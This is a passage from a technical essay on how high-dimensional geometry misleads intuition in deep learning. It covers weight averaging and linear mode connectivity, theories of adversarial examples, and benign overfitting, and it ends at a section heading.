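Ito and colleagues found that very wide networks may not need their neurons reordered before their weights are averaged. They averaged the weights of independently trained ResNet-20s at 32 times normal width without reordering, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 2.7 percentage points below that of the original networks. When they reordered the neurons by weight matching first, the drop was 5.1 points.

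The explanation is a high-dimensional one. Let W_A and W_B be the two networks' weights at some layer, and z_A and z_B the values that reach it. If the averaged network carries the sum of these values, up to a constant factor, the next layer computes

½(W_A + W_B)(z_A + z_B) = ½(W_A z_A + W_B z_B + W_A z_B + W_B z_A).

The last two terms are interference between the networks. Ito and colleagues found that each network's weights respond strongly to only a small share of the available directions. In a very wide layer, these directions are nearly perpendicular to the other network's, so the interference is small. The ReLUs also approximately preserve the sum, and the averaged network behaves like the two originals running side by side.

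Each layer also halves the sum, so after eleven layers without normalization the output is about a thousandth of the average of the two networks' outputs. This doesn't change which class scores highest, but it raises the loss. Ito and colleagues therefore rescaled the outputs before measuring the barrier, which was then 0.087 for the wide ResNets. Without the rescaling, the test loss stayed well above that of the original networks. They found that the effect vanished when they weakened weight decay, because the weights then used more directions, and width helps only if training leaves most of the extra directions unused.

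Near either end of the line between two aligned networks, averaging can even improve accuracy slightly. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, aligned 50 pairs of ResNet-20s at 16 times normal width and moved each network 10% of the way towards its partner. Accuracy on new images rose by an average of 0.18 percentage points. Moving the same distance in a random direction changed it by −0.002 points. The gain also disappeared when they reversed the change in a random half of the weights, so it depends on the direction towards the other network and not just on the distance.

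### Transformers

Reordering units isn't enough for transformers, because we can change their weights in many other ways without changing their outputs. Attention, which combines information from different words, multiplies a "query" vector by a "key" vector to get a score. If we double all the weights that produce queries and halve those that produce keys, every score stays the same. More generally, we can apply any invertible matrix to the queries and cancel it by applying a corresponding matrix to the keys. In transformers with a suitable form of normalization, we can also rotate the vectors passed from layer to layer, as long as we rotate every layer's weights to match. There are infinitely many such changes, whereas the number of reorderings is finite.

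*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) used these symmetries to find the first straight lines with low or zero barriers between independently trained image transformers, and between GPT-2 language models. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2025) did something similar for networks that send each input to a few specialised subnetworks, whose order is also arbitrary.

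In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) extended the method to much larger models. They trained the rotations and invertible matrices for both models at once to lower the loss on the line between the models. The barriers below are for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Pair of language models | Barrier before alignment | Barrier after alignment |
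|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| HuggingFace test models, 1.8 billion | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 8.10 | 1.53 |

Li and Shen describe the barrier at 160 million weights as near zero. Pythia's barrier is no higher at 6.9 billion weights, but OLMo's is more than eight times as high at about the same size, so size alone doesn't determine the barrier's height.

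These figures probably make the models look better connected than they are. Li and Shen trained the alignment on WikiText too, which seems to have improved the models on the line for WikiText in particular. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was about 13 for both 6.9-billion-weight models, but only 9.7 a tenth of the way along the line. It then rose to 15.7 in the middle. Measured from the low point, the loss rises by 0.48, more than twice the reported barrier. Mixing also reduced accuracy on a set of science questions. The original 1-billion-weight model answered 83.9% correctly, compared with 64.4% for the aligned mixture and only 35.5% for a mixture without alignment.

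How researchers choose a line or path affects how much a low loss along it proves. The straight line between two unaltered networks is fixed before anyone measures the loss on it, so a low barrier there is a real finding. Weight matching selects from a huge number of reorderings without using the loss, so a low barrier afterwards is still informative. When an algorithm adjusts a curve or an alignment specifically to lower the loss between the networks, success shows only that a low-loss path exists, and ordinary training might never follow it.

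### Connected networks that work differently

Some people cite connectivity as a reason for optimism about the goals that AI systems will acquire, so it matters whether connected networks reach their answers in the same way. They don't have to. Suppose a classifier computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ describes an object's shape and x₂ its colour, and that shape and colour always agree in the training examples. If the correct output is 1 when both are 1, the loss is

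½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)².

The network (1, 0) uses only shape and the network (0, 1) uses only colour. The loss is zero all along the straight line between them, without any alignment. Yet given an object with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. The barrier is zero only for data in which shape and colour agree.

Ito and colleagues' result is a less artificial case. Their averaged networks worked because the two originals hardly interfered with each other, which can happen even if they learned different things.

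The reverse inference, from a barrier to a difference in mechanism, is safer. Lubana and colleagues (2023) call two networks mechanistically similar if their predictions ignore the same changes to the input, such as a change of background. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) cites a proof that networks which cannot be linearly connected are mechanistically dissimilar. This claim has to allow for reordering the neurons, since the two versions of the |x| network compute the same function but have a barrier between them. In practice, this makes the claim hard to apply to narrow networks, because a barrier that remains after alignment may only mean that the algorithm missed the right reordering.

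Juneja and colleagues (2022) found a case in which loss barriers did separate models that worked differently. They compared text classifiers fine-tuned from the same language model that did about equally well on ordinary test examples. The classifiers fell into groups, with low barriers within each group and high barriers between groups. On specially written sentences, one group behaved as if it ignored word order, while another relied on simple syntactic rules.

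## Why a tiny change to an input can fool a classifier

Most of the drawings so far have been of weight space. Drawings of input space, where each point is an image, have misled people in a different way. A typical one shows photographs of cats as crosses, photographs of dogs as circles, and the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes, as a curve between them. A few points lie close to the curve, but most are far from it.

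The drawing suggests that an accurate classifier should be safe from small changes. If nearly all new photographs are on the correct side of the boundary and far from it, only a big change to a photograph should change its label.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs so slightly that people could hardly see the difference, yet accurate networks misclassified them. This worked on practically every image they tried. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so the cause wasn't a quirk of one training run.

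Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the misclassified inputs form pockets so rare that test images practically never land in one, but so widely scattered that almost every image has one nearby. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers. A number drawn at random is practically never rational, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. The comparison shows that pockets can be both rare and close to almost every image, but it doesn't explain why a trained network would have them.

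### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed a simpler explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Suppose a classifier computes a score Σwᵢxᵢ from the n pixel values of an image. If each value may change by at most ε, the score can change by at most

ε·Σ|wᵢ| = ε·m·n,

where m is the average size of the weights.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose each value runs from 0 to 1 and a linear classifier gives it a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every value by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, can then move the score by up to 5.9. If the signs of the changes are random, the score typically moves by only 0.015, just as a random step in weight space has far less effect than a worst-case one.

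Real networks are approximately linear over short distances. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows that, for any differentiable loss, changing each input coordinate by up to a small ε can raise the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that misclassified inputs occur in long unbroken stretches along a worst-case direction, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they lie in small, isolated pockets.

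Despite the factor n, more pixels make a classifier more fragile only if something leads it to give all of them noticeable weight. If we enlarge an image by copying each pixel into a block of b by b identical pixels, and give each copy the original pixel's weight divided by b², the score doesn't change, and neither does the effect of changing every value by ε.

One reason is that the evidence for a class may be spread thinly over many pixel values. Suppose an image has n pixel values, each an independent Gaussian with variance 1 and mean a for one class and −a for the other. The best classifier adds up the values and checks the sign of the total, and its accuracy depends only on a√n. If a = 3/√n, the classifier is right 99.87% of the time. With 150,528 values, a is 0.0077, so shifting every value by 0.0077 toward the other class is enough to flip the classifier's label for a typical image.

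In this example a typical image is 3 units from the decision boundary and about 549 units from any other image of its class. With only two pixels, images would typically be about 2 units apart, so they would be closer to each other than to the boundary. This difference in relative distance seems to be the main flaw in the drawing. We judge a point's distance from the boundary by the gaps between points, so on paper a point near the boundary looks like an exception. In high dimensions every point can be close to the boundary compared with those gaps, even though the classifier almost never makes a mistake.

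The linear account is probably incomplete. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) objects that attacks work better when they follow the slope as it changes than when they use it only once, which suggests that curvature matters too.

### The argument from concentration of measure

A more ambitious argument tries to show that adversarial examples are unavoidable whatever the classifier computes. It goes roughly like this:

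1. The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions.
2. The classifier gets some share μ of the sphere wrong, where μ may be small but not astronomically small.
3. Among all regions with that share, a round cap is on average the farthest from the other points of the sphere (a consequence of the isoperimetric inequality).
4. In high dimensions, even a small cap is close to almost every point.

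So almost every input is close to an error, however the errors are arranged.

Step 4 is the surprising one. A single coordinate of a random point on the sphere is typically about 1/√n. For large n, the cap holding 1% of the sphere starts where the first coordinate is about 2.33/√n. The cap is centred on the pole but reaches almost to the equator, where nearly all the points are, so an ordinary point needs to move only about 2.33/√n to reach it. On a globe of radius 1, the average distance to a 1% cap is about 1.2. In 500 dimensions it is about 0.10, and in 150,528 dimensions it is about 0.006.

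Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a bound on the average distance d from a random input to the nearest error. It is approximately

d ≤ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The distance grows very slowly as the classifier improves. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles it.

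To test the bound, they built a task in which the data really are spread evenly. Each input lies on one of two spheres with the same centre, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the network has to classify it by sphere. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. But a search of the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on it. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart. For an error rate of one in 10 million, the bound would allow an average distance of at most 0.23.

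The same search found no errors in networks trained in fewer than 100 dimensions, although that doesn't prove there were none.

Gilmer and colleagues also plotted two-dimensional slices of the 500-dimensional input space. In a random slice, the two spheres appear as circles and the network's decision boundary runs between them. In a slice chosen to contain two of the worst errors, the network misclassifies the entire outer circle. Someone who looked only at random slices would conclude that the network had solved the task.

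A simpler network shows how the errors stay hidden. Its decision boundary is the ellipsoid

α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where the zᵢ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. It classifies every point correctly only if every αᵢ is between 0.59 and 1. At a typical point of the inner sphere, though, each zᵢ² is about 1/500, so the sum is close to the average of the αᵢ, and the network is nearly always right if the average is in the range. After training on a million examples, 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside it, yet Gilmer and colleagues estimated the error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. The mistakes lie near the axes with bad coefficients, where random points practically never fall.

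With unlimited training data, all 500 coefficients ended up in the correct range and there were no adversarial examples. So high dimension made a small error rate much more harmful than it looks, but it didn't make adversarial examples inevitable, even on this task.

### A theorem that covers perfect classifiers

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a result that doesn't need the classifier to make any errors. Scale the pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so that images lie in an n-dimensional cube. Consider a class c to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and let U be the greatest density of that class anywhere, compared with an even spread over the cube. Then a random image of the class is either misclassified already or within a distance ε of an image with a different label, with probability at least

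1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

(The published statement has an extra factor of 2 in the exponent, which its proof doesn't support.)

For a class spread evenly over the whole cube, U is 1, so with ε = 1 the probability is at least 99.3% in any dimension. Two random points in the cube are about 23 apart in 3,072 dimensions and 158 apart in 150,528, so a change of length 1 becomes tiny relative to that distance as the dimension grows.

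Since the theorem applies to perfect classifiers, the new label may be correct. If the classes together filled the cube, a short step could turn a real member of one class into a real member of another. People find adversarial examples alarming because the altered picture still obviously shows a cat, and the theorem doesn't address that.

The theorem's guarantee also depends on U. Suppose every pixel value is between 0 and 0.4 in one class and between 0.6 and 1 in the other. A classifier that checks whether the average brightness is above 0.5 is always right, and changing each pixel by less than 0.1 can't fool it, however many pixels there are. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because each class fills only 0.4ⁿ of the cube. U is therefore at least 2.5ⁿ, and the guaranteed probability is below zero unless ε is larger than the typical distance between random points.

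### Testing the premises on real images

Shafahi and colleagues doubted that dimension was the cause, and used handwritten digits from MNIST to separate its effect from that of the data. They enlarged the digits by copying each pixel into a b-by-b block, and proved that the change needed to fool every possible classifier then becomes exactly b times as long. The images, as vectors, also become b times as long, so the enlarged digits are no easier to attack in principle. The density U grows just fast enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions.

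Ordinary networks became much more vulnerable on the enlarged digits. But other networks had adversarial training, which means training on altered images with their correct labels. The change needed to fool these networks doubled when the width of the image doubled, as the theorem predicts. Shafahi and colleagues then compared digits enlarged to 3,136 dimensions with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072, and found the photographs far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. They concluded that the complexity of the images matters more than the number of pixels.

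Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap between the geometry and real networks. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of MNIST digits and is on average 6.59 away from a random digit. For a real network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from a random digit to the nearest error was only 1.3, about five times closer than it had to be. The direction in which the errors lie matters a lot, because digits vary much more in some directions than in others. Another hypothetical set, placed along a direction in which digits hardly vary, contained just 0.01% of them but was on average only 0.084 away. This can't happen on a sphere, because all directions there are alike.

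*Adversarial examples might be avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) shows that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localized, meaning that nearly all of its members fit into a volume that shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. The paper also proves that a robust classifier does exist if the classes are localized and far enough apart. Localization alone isn't enough, because two localized classes could still be next to each other.

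Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, checked whether real classes are localized. They used photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, photographs of 30 kinds of food, and pictures from 10 AI image generators, where the task is to name the generator. They scaled each collection to several sizes, so the content stayed the same while the dimension changed. For each class they found the volume V of a box that holds all its images, with sides along the principal directions, and computed

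λ = −(ln V)/n.

If V, the fraction of input space that a class fills, shrinks exponentially with the number of input dimensions n, then λ = −ln(V)/n stays above some positive number as n grows. The average λ over the seeds rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, where a class fills about 1 part in 10^34,900 of the space.

These volumes are probably too small. The method needs more images than dimensions, and most classes had only a few hundred originals, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues generated at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering them, and these variants are likely to stay closer to the originals than new photographs would. But λ would have to be hundreds of times too large for the theorem to cover changes as small as those that fool real networks. The theorem is informative only if πγ is larger than about λ, where γ is the mean squared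 change per pixel value. When they attacked networks trained on these collections, a γ below 0.001 was always enough to fool the networks on 90% of the images. With λ = 0.80, the theorem is informative only when γ is above about 0.25, which is a typical change of half the full brightness range.

So the premises of the theorem fail for real images, but larger images were still easier to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, covering four designs, four image sizes from 64 to 400 pixels across, and either no defence or one of three kinds. The table shows the change needed to fool the most robust network at the smallest and largest sizes on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The typical change per pixel value is a percentage of the brightness range, and the total length of the change is calculated from it.

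| Images | Per value, 64 × 64 | Per value, 400 × 400 | Total length, 64 × 64 | Total length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 2.6% | 0.66% | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 1.8% | 0.75% | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Image generators | 0.84% | 0.18% | 0.93 | 1.2 |

Larger images are easier to fool if we measure the change per value, which falls by a factor of between 2 and 5, but harder if we measure the total length of the change, which rises. If U stayed the same as images grew, concentration would cap the total length at a fixed value. If larger images were smaller ones with copied pixels, the total length would grow 6.25-fold and the change per value would stay the same. The measurements fall between these two cases.

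There is also reason to doubt that the number of inputs to the network is what matters. One of the four designs, based on CLIP, rescales every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so its network always receives 150,528 values. When it had no defence, the mean squared change needed to fool it on the seeds still fell tenfold between the smallest and largest images. The difference must therefore come from the detail in the images, the changes that the original resolution allows, or both. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the design of networks is mainly responsible. Zhao thinks that concentration alone is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples.

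### Directions that the training data never use

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) attributes this vulnerability to codimension, the difference between the dimension of the space and the dimension of the data within it. If photographs lie on a thin curved sheet within the space of all possible images, training teaches a network how to label points on the sheet but barely constrains how it labels points just off it, and there are thousands of directions in which to leave the sheet.

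One experiment placed two concentric circles, of radius 1 and 3, in a space with up to hundreds of extra dimensions. Every point on the circles has zero for all its extra coordinates. The best possible boundary is a distance of 1 from both circles. Networks trained on 1,000 points from each circle became steadily easier to fool as the number of extra dimensions grew.

When gradient descent updates a weight in the first layer, the update is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies. If that input is zero in every training example, the weight keeps its random starting value unless training includes weight decay. The network's response to a change in that input is therefore left over from its random starting weights.

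High dimensions don't cause the same trouble for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point. Moving a point off the plane of the circles adds the same amount to its squared distance from every training point, so its nearest neighbour stays the same. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found that this classifier correctly labelled nearly all the points that fooled the networks.

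They also measured the angles of the adversarial changes and report that nearly all were close to perpendicular to the circle. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a high-dimensional space almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to a curve. The table compares their measurements with the share of random directions that would be that close to perpendicular.

| Codimension | Adversarial changes within 10° of perpendicular | Random directions within 10° of perpendicular |
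|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | 99.99% |

The falling robustness is better evidence for the theory than the angles are. At codimension 500, the adversarial changes were less often perpendicular than random ones. "Perpendicular" also includes the direction straight to the other circle, so even the first two rows don't show that the networks failed in the unused dimensions.

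Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel added an account of training in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021). They argue that the decision boundary first moves very close to the sheet of natural images, then slowly develops shallow dimples that put each training image on its correct side. If the page represents the sheet of images, the model puts the boundary almost parallel to it, just above some points and just below others, whereas the usual drawing shows the boundary cutting across the page between the cats and the dogs. Moving from a cat to a dog along the page takes a large change to the image, but a small change perpendicular to the page is enough to cross the boundary. The model would also explain why adversarial changes tend to look like noise and not like features of the other class.

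### Clues that people don't use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) argues that images contain many patterns that predict the class but that people don't notice, and that a network trained only for accuracy will use them. Since many of these patterns are faint, a small change can replace the ones typical of cats with the ones typical of dogs, without affecting anything a person would look at. Ilyas and colleagues therefore don't regard the changed classification as a mistake by the network.

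"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment in which researchers altered images so that a network would misclassify them, then labelled each image with the network's wrong answer. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with pictures of cats marked as dogs. But a new network trained only on these images did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. If adversarial changes were meaningless noise, the new network should have learned nothing useful from them.

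The example with thinly spread evidence works the same way. Each pixel has a tiny but real connection with the class, and a classifier that ignored such weak cues would be less accurate. The results of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also fit this explanation fairly well. The mean squared change needed to fool the networks fell most, by a factor of more than 20, for the image-generator task, where the researchers think classification relies on weaker cues.

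### Class regions that are too large

Salvatore and colleagues looked at the whole set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class, which they call its perceptual manifold. For CIFAR-10 they required a confidence above 90%. They started from images of random noise, adjusted each one until the network was confident that it belonged to the class, and measured how many dimensions the resulting collection occupied. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

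(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances of the images along their principal directions. It equals 1 if all the variation is along one line, and n if it is the same in all n directions.

| Images or network | Dimensions available | Participation ratio of a class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3,072 | about 10 |
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 |
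| ImageNet photographs | 150,528 | about 20 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | more than 130,000 |

For CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a description, the figure was above 135,000, and it was just as high for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

They think this explains adversarial examples, because any image will be close to a region that extends in nearly every direction. They illustrate this with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional cube. Each of the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid is flat adds 1/6 to the average squared distance from a random point. For D = 3,072, the average squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

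The theory predicts that more robust networks should have class regions that are lower in dimension and farther from random images. Salvatore and colleagues found both trends clearly across 18 networks, whose accuracy under attack ranged from 0% to more than 70%. In the most robust networks, a few classes had participation ratios near 100, and some of the images generated for them were recognizable as horses, dogs or deer. Nearly all the other generated images looked like noise.

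Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues have some independent evidence that every class is close to every image. For images of 400 by 400 pixels, a change that produced a particular wrong answer was on average only 1.5 to 2 times as long as one that produced any wrong answer.

The dimensions themselves are harder to interpret, because uniform random noise already has a participation ratio of about 3,072. If a network becomes confident after a very small adjustment, the collected images are still almost entirely noise, so their measured dimension has to be high. The images from standard networks fit this pattern, since their variances are nearly equal in all directions, at around 0.1, close to the starting noise's variance of 1/12, or 0.083. The correlation between dimension and distance is therefore partly a product of the method, because a region close to the starting points will look high-dimensional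 whatever its real shape.

The comparison with people is also misleading, because the figure of 10 describes only the natural photographs in a class, and a person would recognize other images as members of it too. A photograph of a cat is still obviously a cat if we add faint noise to every pixel, so the region of images that a person would call a cat also extends at least a little way in all 3,072 directions.

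A region can have a high dimension but a small volume, as a tiny ball in image space does. Salvatore and colleagues describe the region for a single class as filling nearly all of image space, but a network can't be more than 90% confident of two classes at once, so its ten regions don't overlap and can't each fill most of the space. A region can still be close to nearly everything in the space without filling it. The concentration argument shows that a modest share of the cube is enough, and that argument does apply to random noise, which is spread evenly over the cube.

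### Predictions that separate the explanations

These explanations are partly compatible. For example, a faint pattern that people ignore could also be a direction in which natural images hardly vary. But the explanations lead to some different predictions.

Concentration does not fully explain adversarial examples on MNIST. If it did, an accurate network could become more robust only by making fewer ordinary errors, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that adversarial training has increased robustness on MNIST without reducing the error rate.

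The codimension and dimpled-manifold accounts imply that, to fool a classifier, a change that keeps an image natural must be much larger than one that doesn't. As Salvatore and colleagues note, researchers have also found adversarial examples among natural-looking images, so a change can fool a classifier without leaving the sheet of natural images. The sizes of the changes matter more for testing this prediction, and measuring them requires a good model of which images are natural.

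Networks can learn real classes from images that look mislabelled, as the account of Ilyas and colleagues predicted. Shamir and colleagues argue that their own model also explains this result, so it may not favour one account over the other.

Salvatore and colleagues' theory implies that lowering the dimension of a network's class regions should make it robust, whatever training method is used to do so. Their evidence comes from existing networks that were not trained to lower this dimension. Most were trained with some form of adversarial training, which could increase robustness and reduce the measured dimension without either effect causing the other.

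Image size might also help to distinguish the codimension account from the feature account. Copying pixels adds directions in which the data don't vary, but no new clues. Real fine detail adds both. Enlarging digits by copying pixels made ordinarily trained networks more fragile, but adversarial training removed the effect. With photographs that had more real detail, fragility increased even in adversarially trained networks. We would expect this if unused directions mainly harm ordinary training, while fine detail supplies faint clues that adversarial training doesn't fully suppress. But the two experiments used different images and networks, so a fairer test would enlarge the same photographs in both ways.

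## Fitting the training data and staying close to it

When reasoning about inputs that nobody has tampered with, people often use a simpler picture, the textbook plot of a curve through a few noisy data points. The horizontal axis is the input, the vertical axis is the output, and the curve is the model's prediction.

People have applied three intuitions from scatter plots to networks whose inputs have thousands of dimensions. The first is that a curve passing through every data point has to bend to fit the noise in each one, so it will presumably be wrong between them. The second is that new inputs should mostly fall between old ones, where inputs are familiar to the model. The third is that the most familiar inputs should be those where the data points are densest.

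### A curve through every dot

A model overfits when it fits the noise in its training examples and so predicts new ones badly. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a standard textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained an image classifier with 1,649,402 weights on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Without any of the usual measures against overfitting, it classified every training image correctly and still got 85.75% of new ones right. They then replaced all the training labels with random ones and retrained the network. It fitted those labels perfectly too, but its accuracy on new images fell to 9.78%, no better than guessing. An inability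 to fit noise therefore can't explain why the network did well on new images after training on the real labels.

When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks fitted the wrong labels along with the right ones, and the error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels. Fitting noise did some harm, but the networks still learned from the correct labels. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) describes overfitting in many practical cases as between harmful and harmless, but much closer to harmless.

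Belkin and colleagues studied how error changes as a model grows. In one experiment, they trained a two-layer network on 10,000 handwritten digits, keeping the first layer's random weights fixed and adjusting only the output weights. As they added hidden units, the error on new digits first fell and then rose, as textbooks predict. It peaked at 10,000 units, where the network could only just fit every training digit. With more units, the error fell again and ended up below its earlier minimum. This pattern is called double descent.

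At the peak there is essentially one way to fit all the examples, and it tends to require very large weights. With more units there are many ways to fit them, and Belkin and colleagues chose the one with the smallest weights, which tends to give a smoother function. In their version of the textbook plot, 4,000 random ReLUs fit the same 10 dots with a visibly smoother curve than 40 do, and the weights are less than a quarter as large after adjusting for the number of units. The input in that plot is one-dimensional, and the extra dimensions are all in weight space. The textbook picture is misleading even for one-dimensional data, because it shows a curve with barely enough freedom to reach all the dots.

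Some large networks are not past the peak. Belkin and colleagues estimate that fitting ImageNet exactly may take about a billion weights, more than many ImageNet classifiers have, and they think the textbook account describes those classifiers better.

They also describe choosing the smoothest exact fit as a form of Occam's razor. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object that this leaves a gap in the explanation. Classical theorems guarantee that a model from a sufficiently limited class will do about as well on new data as on its training data. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of an individual model. Without one, the claim that smooth fits predict well is an assumption about the data.

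Part of the conflict with textbooks comes from where error is measured, not from large models. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, points out that classical statistics mostly measured error at the training inputs, with fresh noise in the outputs. If the noise has variance σ², a curve through every training point has an average squared error of 2σ², because the old and new noise add up, whereas the true curve has an error of σ². Overfitting is always harmful by this measure. Machine learning measures error at new inputs, where the error depends on what the curve does between the training points.

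Curth found that, with only 100 examples in five dimensions, averaging several neighbours gave less systematic error at new inputs than predicting from the single nearest example. This contradicts another textbook rule, that averaging increases systematic error because it blurs the details.

### Where the noise goes

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when a linear model can fit noisy data exactly and still predict almost as well as possible.

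Suppose each input consists of one useful number x, with variance 1, and p useless numbers, which form a vector z. Each useless number has variance τ/p, so the squared length of z is about τ. The output y is x plus noise of variance σ². We fit wx + v·z exactly to n examples, choosing the w and v that minimize w² + |v|².

If p is much larger than n, the z vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular, so v can correct each prediction without disturbing the others. Raising the prediction for example i by rᵢ takes a component rᵢzᵢ/τ, which adds rᵢ²/τ to |v|². The required correction is rᵢ = yᵢ − wxᵢ, so the smallest exact fit is approximately the one that minimizes

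Σ(yᵢ − wxᵢ)² + τw².

This is the formula for ridge regression, a standard method for fitting a smooth line to noisy points without passing through all of them. The exact fit uses nearly the same w, and v fits the remaining noise. A new input's z is nearly perpendicular to the z of every training input, so v hardly affects the new prediction. With n = 100, p = 10,000 and τ = 1, v adds about 1% of σ² to the squared error, and the error in w adds about another 1%.

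Plotted against x alone, the model's prediction looks like a straight line with a separate spike at each training example. The model is also less accurate at its training inputs than at new inputs. With fresh noise in the outputs, its squared error is 2σ² at the training inputs and about 1.02σ² at new ones.

Bartlett and colleagues proved a general version. Up to constant factors, the noise adds

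σ²(k/n + n/R)

to the error, where k is the number of high-variance directions in the data and R is the participation ratio of the variances in all the others, the same measure that Salvatore and colleagues applied to class regions. In the example k = 1 and R = 10,000, which gives 2% again. The model also has to recover the signal, and this requires the total variance to be small compared with n times the largest single variance.

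A large number of dimensions is therefore not enough to make overfitting harmless. Suppose all 10,000 input numbers have variance 1 and only one is useful. The smallest exact fit to 100 examples then spreads over so many useless directions that it misses about 99% of the signal, even without noise. Infinitely many dimensions don't guarantee harmless overfitting either. For one natural family of fixed distributions, Bartlett and colleagues found that it occurs only if the variances shrink at almost exactly one rate.

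These results don't transfer directly to deep networks, as Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge. Their proof assumes that the coordinates of the data are independent after a rotation, which isn't true of the features inside a network. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that overfitting generally stops being harmless even in linear regression if the true relationship isn't linear.

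### Harmless overfitting in few dimensions

Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, argue that high dimension is essential for at least one method. The method predicts with a sum of bumps, one centred on each training input, that fall off with distance as exp(−c|x − x′|). Their heights are set so that the sum passes through every training point.

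They proved that, in a fixed number of dimensions (odd, to simplify the proof), the error stays above a positive constant however many examples there are, even if we choose the width of the bumps after seeing the data. With wide bumps, the noise at each dot pulls the curve away from the signal in a region around it, and these regions together cover a fixed share of the space. With narrow bumps, the curve drops towards zero between the dots and misses the signal there.

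Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues reply in *Mind the spikes* (2023) that the smoothness of the curve matters, not the dimension. They add a very narrow bump of small height ρ to each wide one. The narrow bumps fit the noise, and the wide ones behave almost as they would in ridge regression with a penalty of ρ. The algebra is the same as in the linear example, with narrow bumps in place of useless inputs. Haas and colleagues prove that with suitable widths and heights, the error falls to the lowest possible level in any fixed dimension.

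They did the same for a neural network by adding a fine ripple to its ReLUs, so that each unit computes approximately

max(0, x) + 0.014·sin(100x + π/4).

They trained a network with 20,000 such units on 15 noisy points on a circle. It fitted every point, and its error on new points was close to the best possible. With ordinary ReLUs, the same training gave a smooth curve that overfitted harmfully.

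High dimension is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for harmless overfitting. The model must fit the noise in a place that new inputs rarely reach, which can be a narrow spike or a large set of little-used directions. But ordinary networks lack the ripples that produce such spikes, and Haas and colleagues also proved that extremely wide ReLU networks overfit harmfully in a fixed dimension. High dimension probably matters a good deal for the networks people use.

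### Whether new inputs lie between old ones

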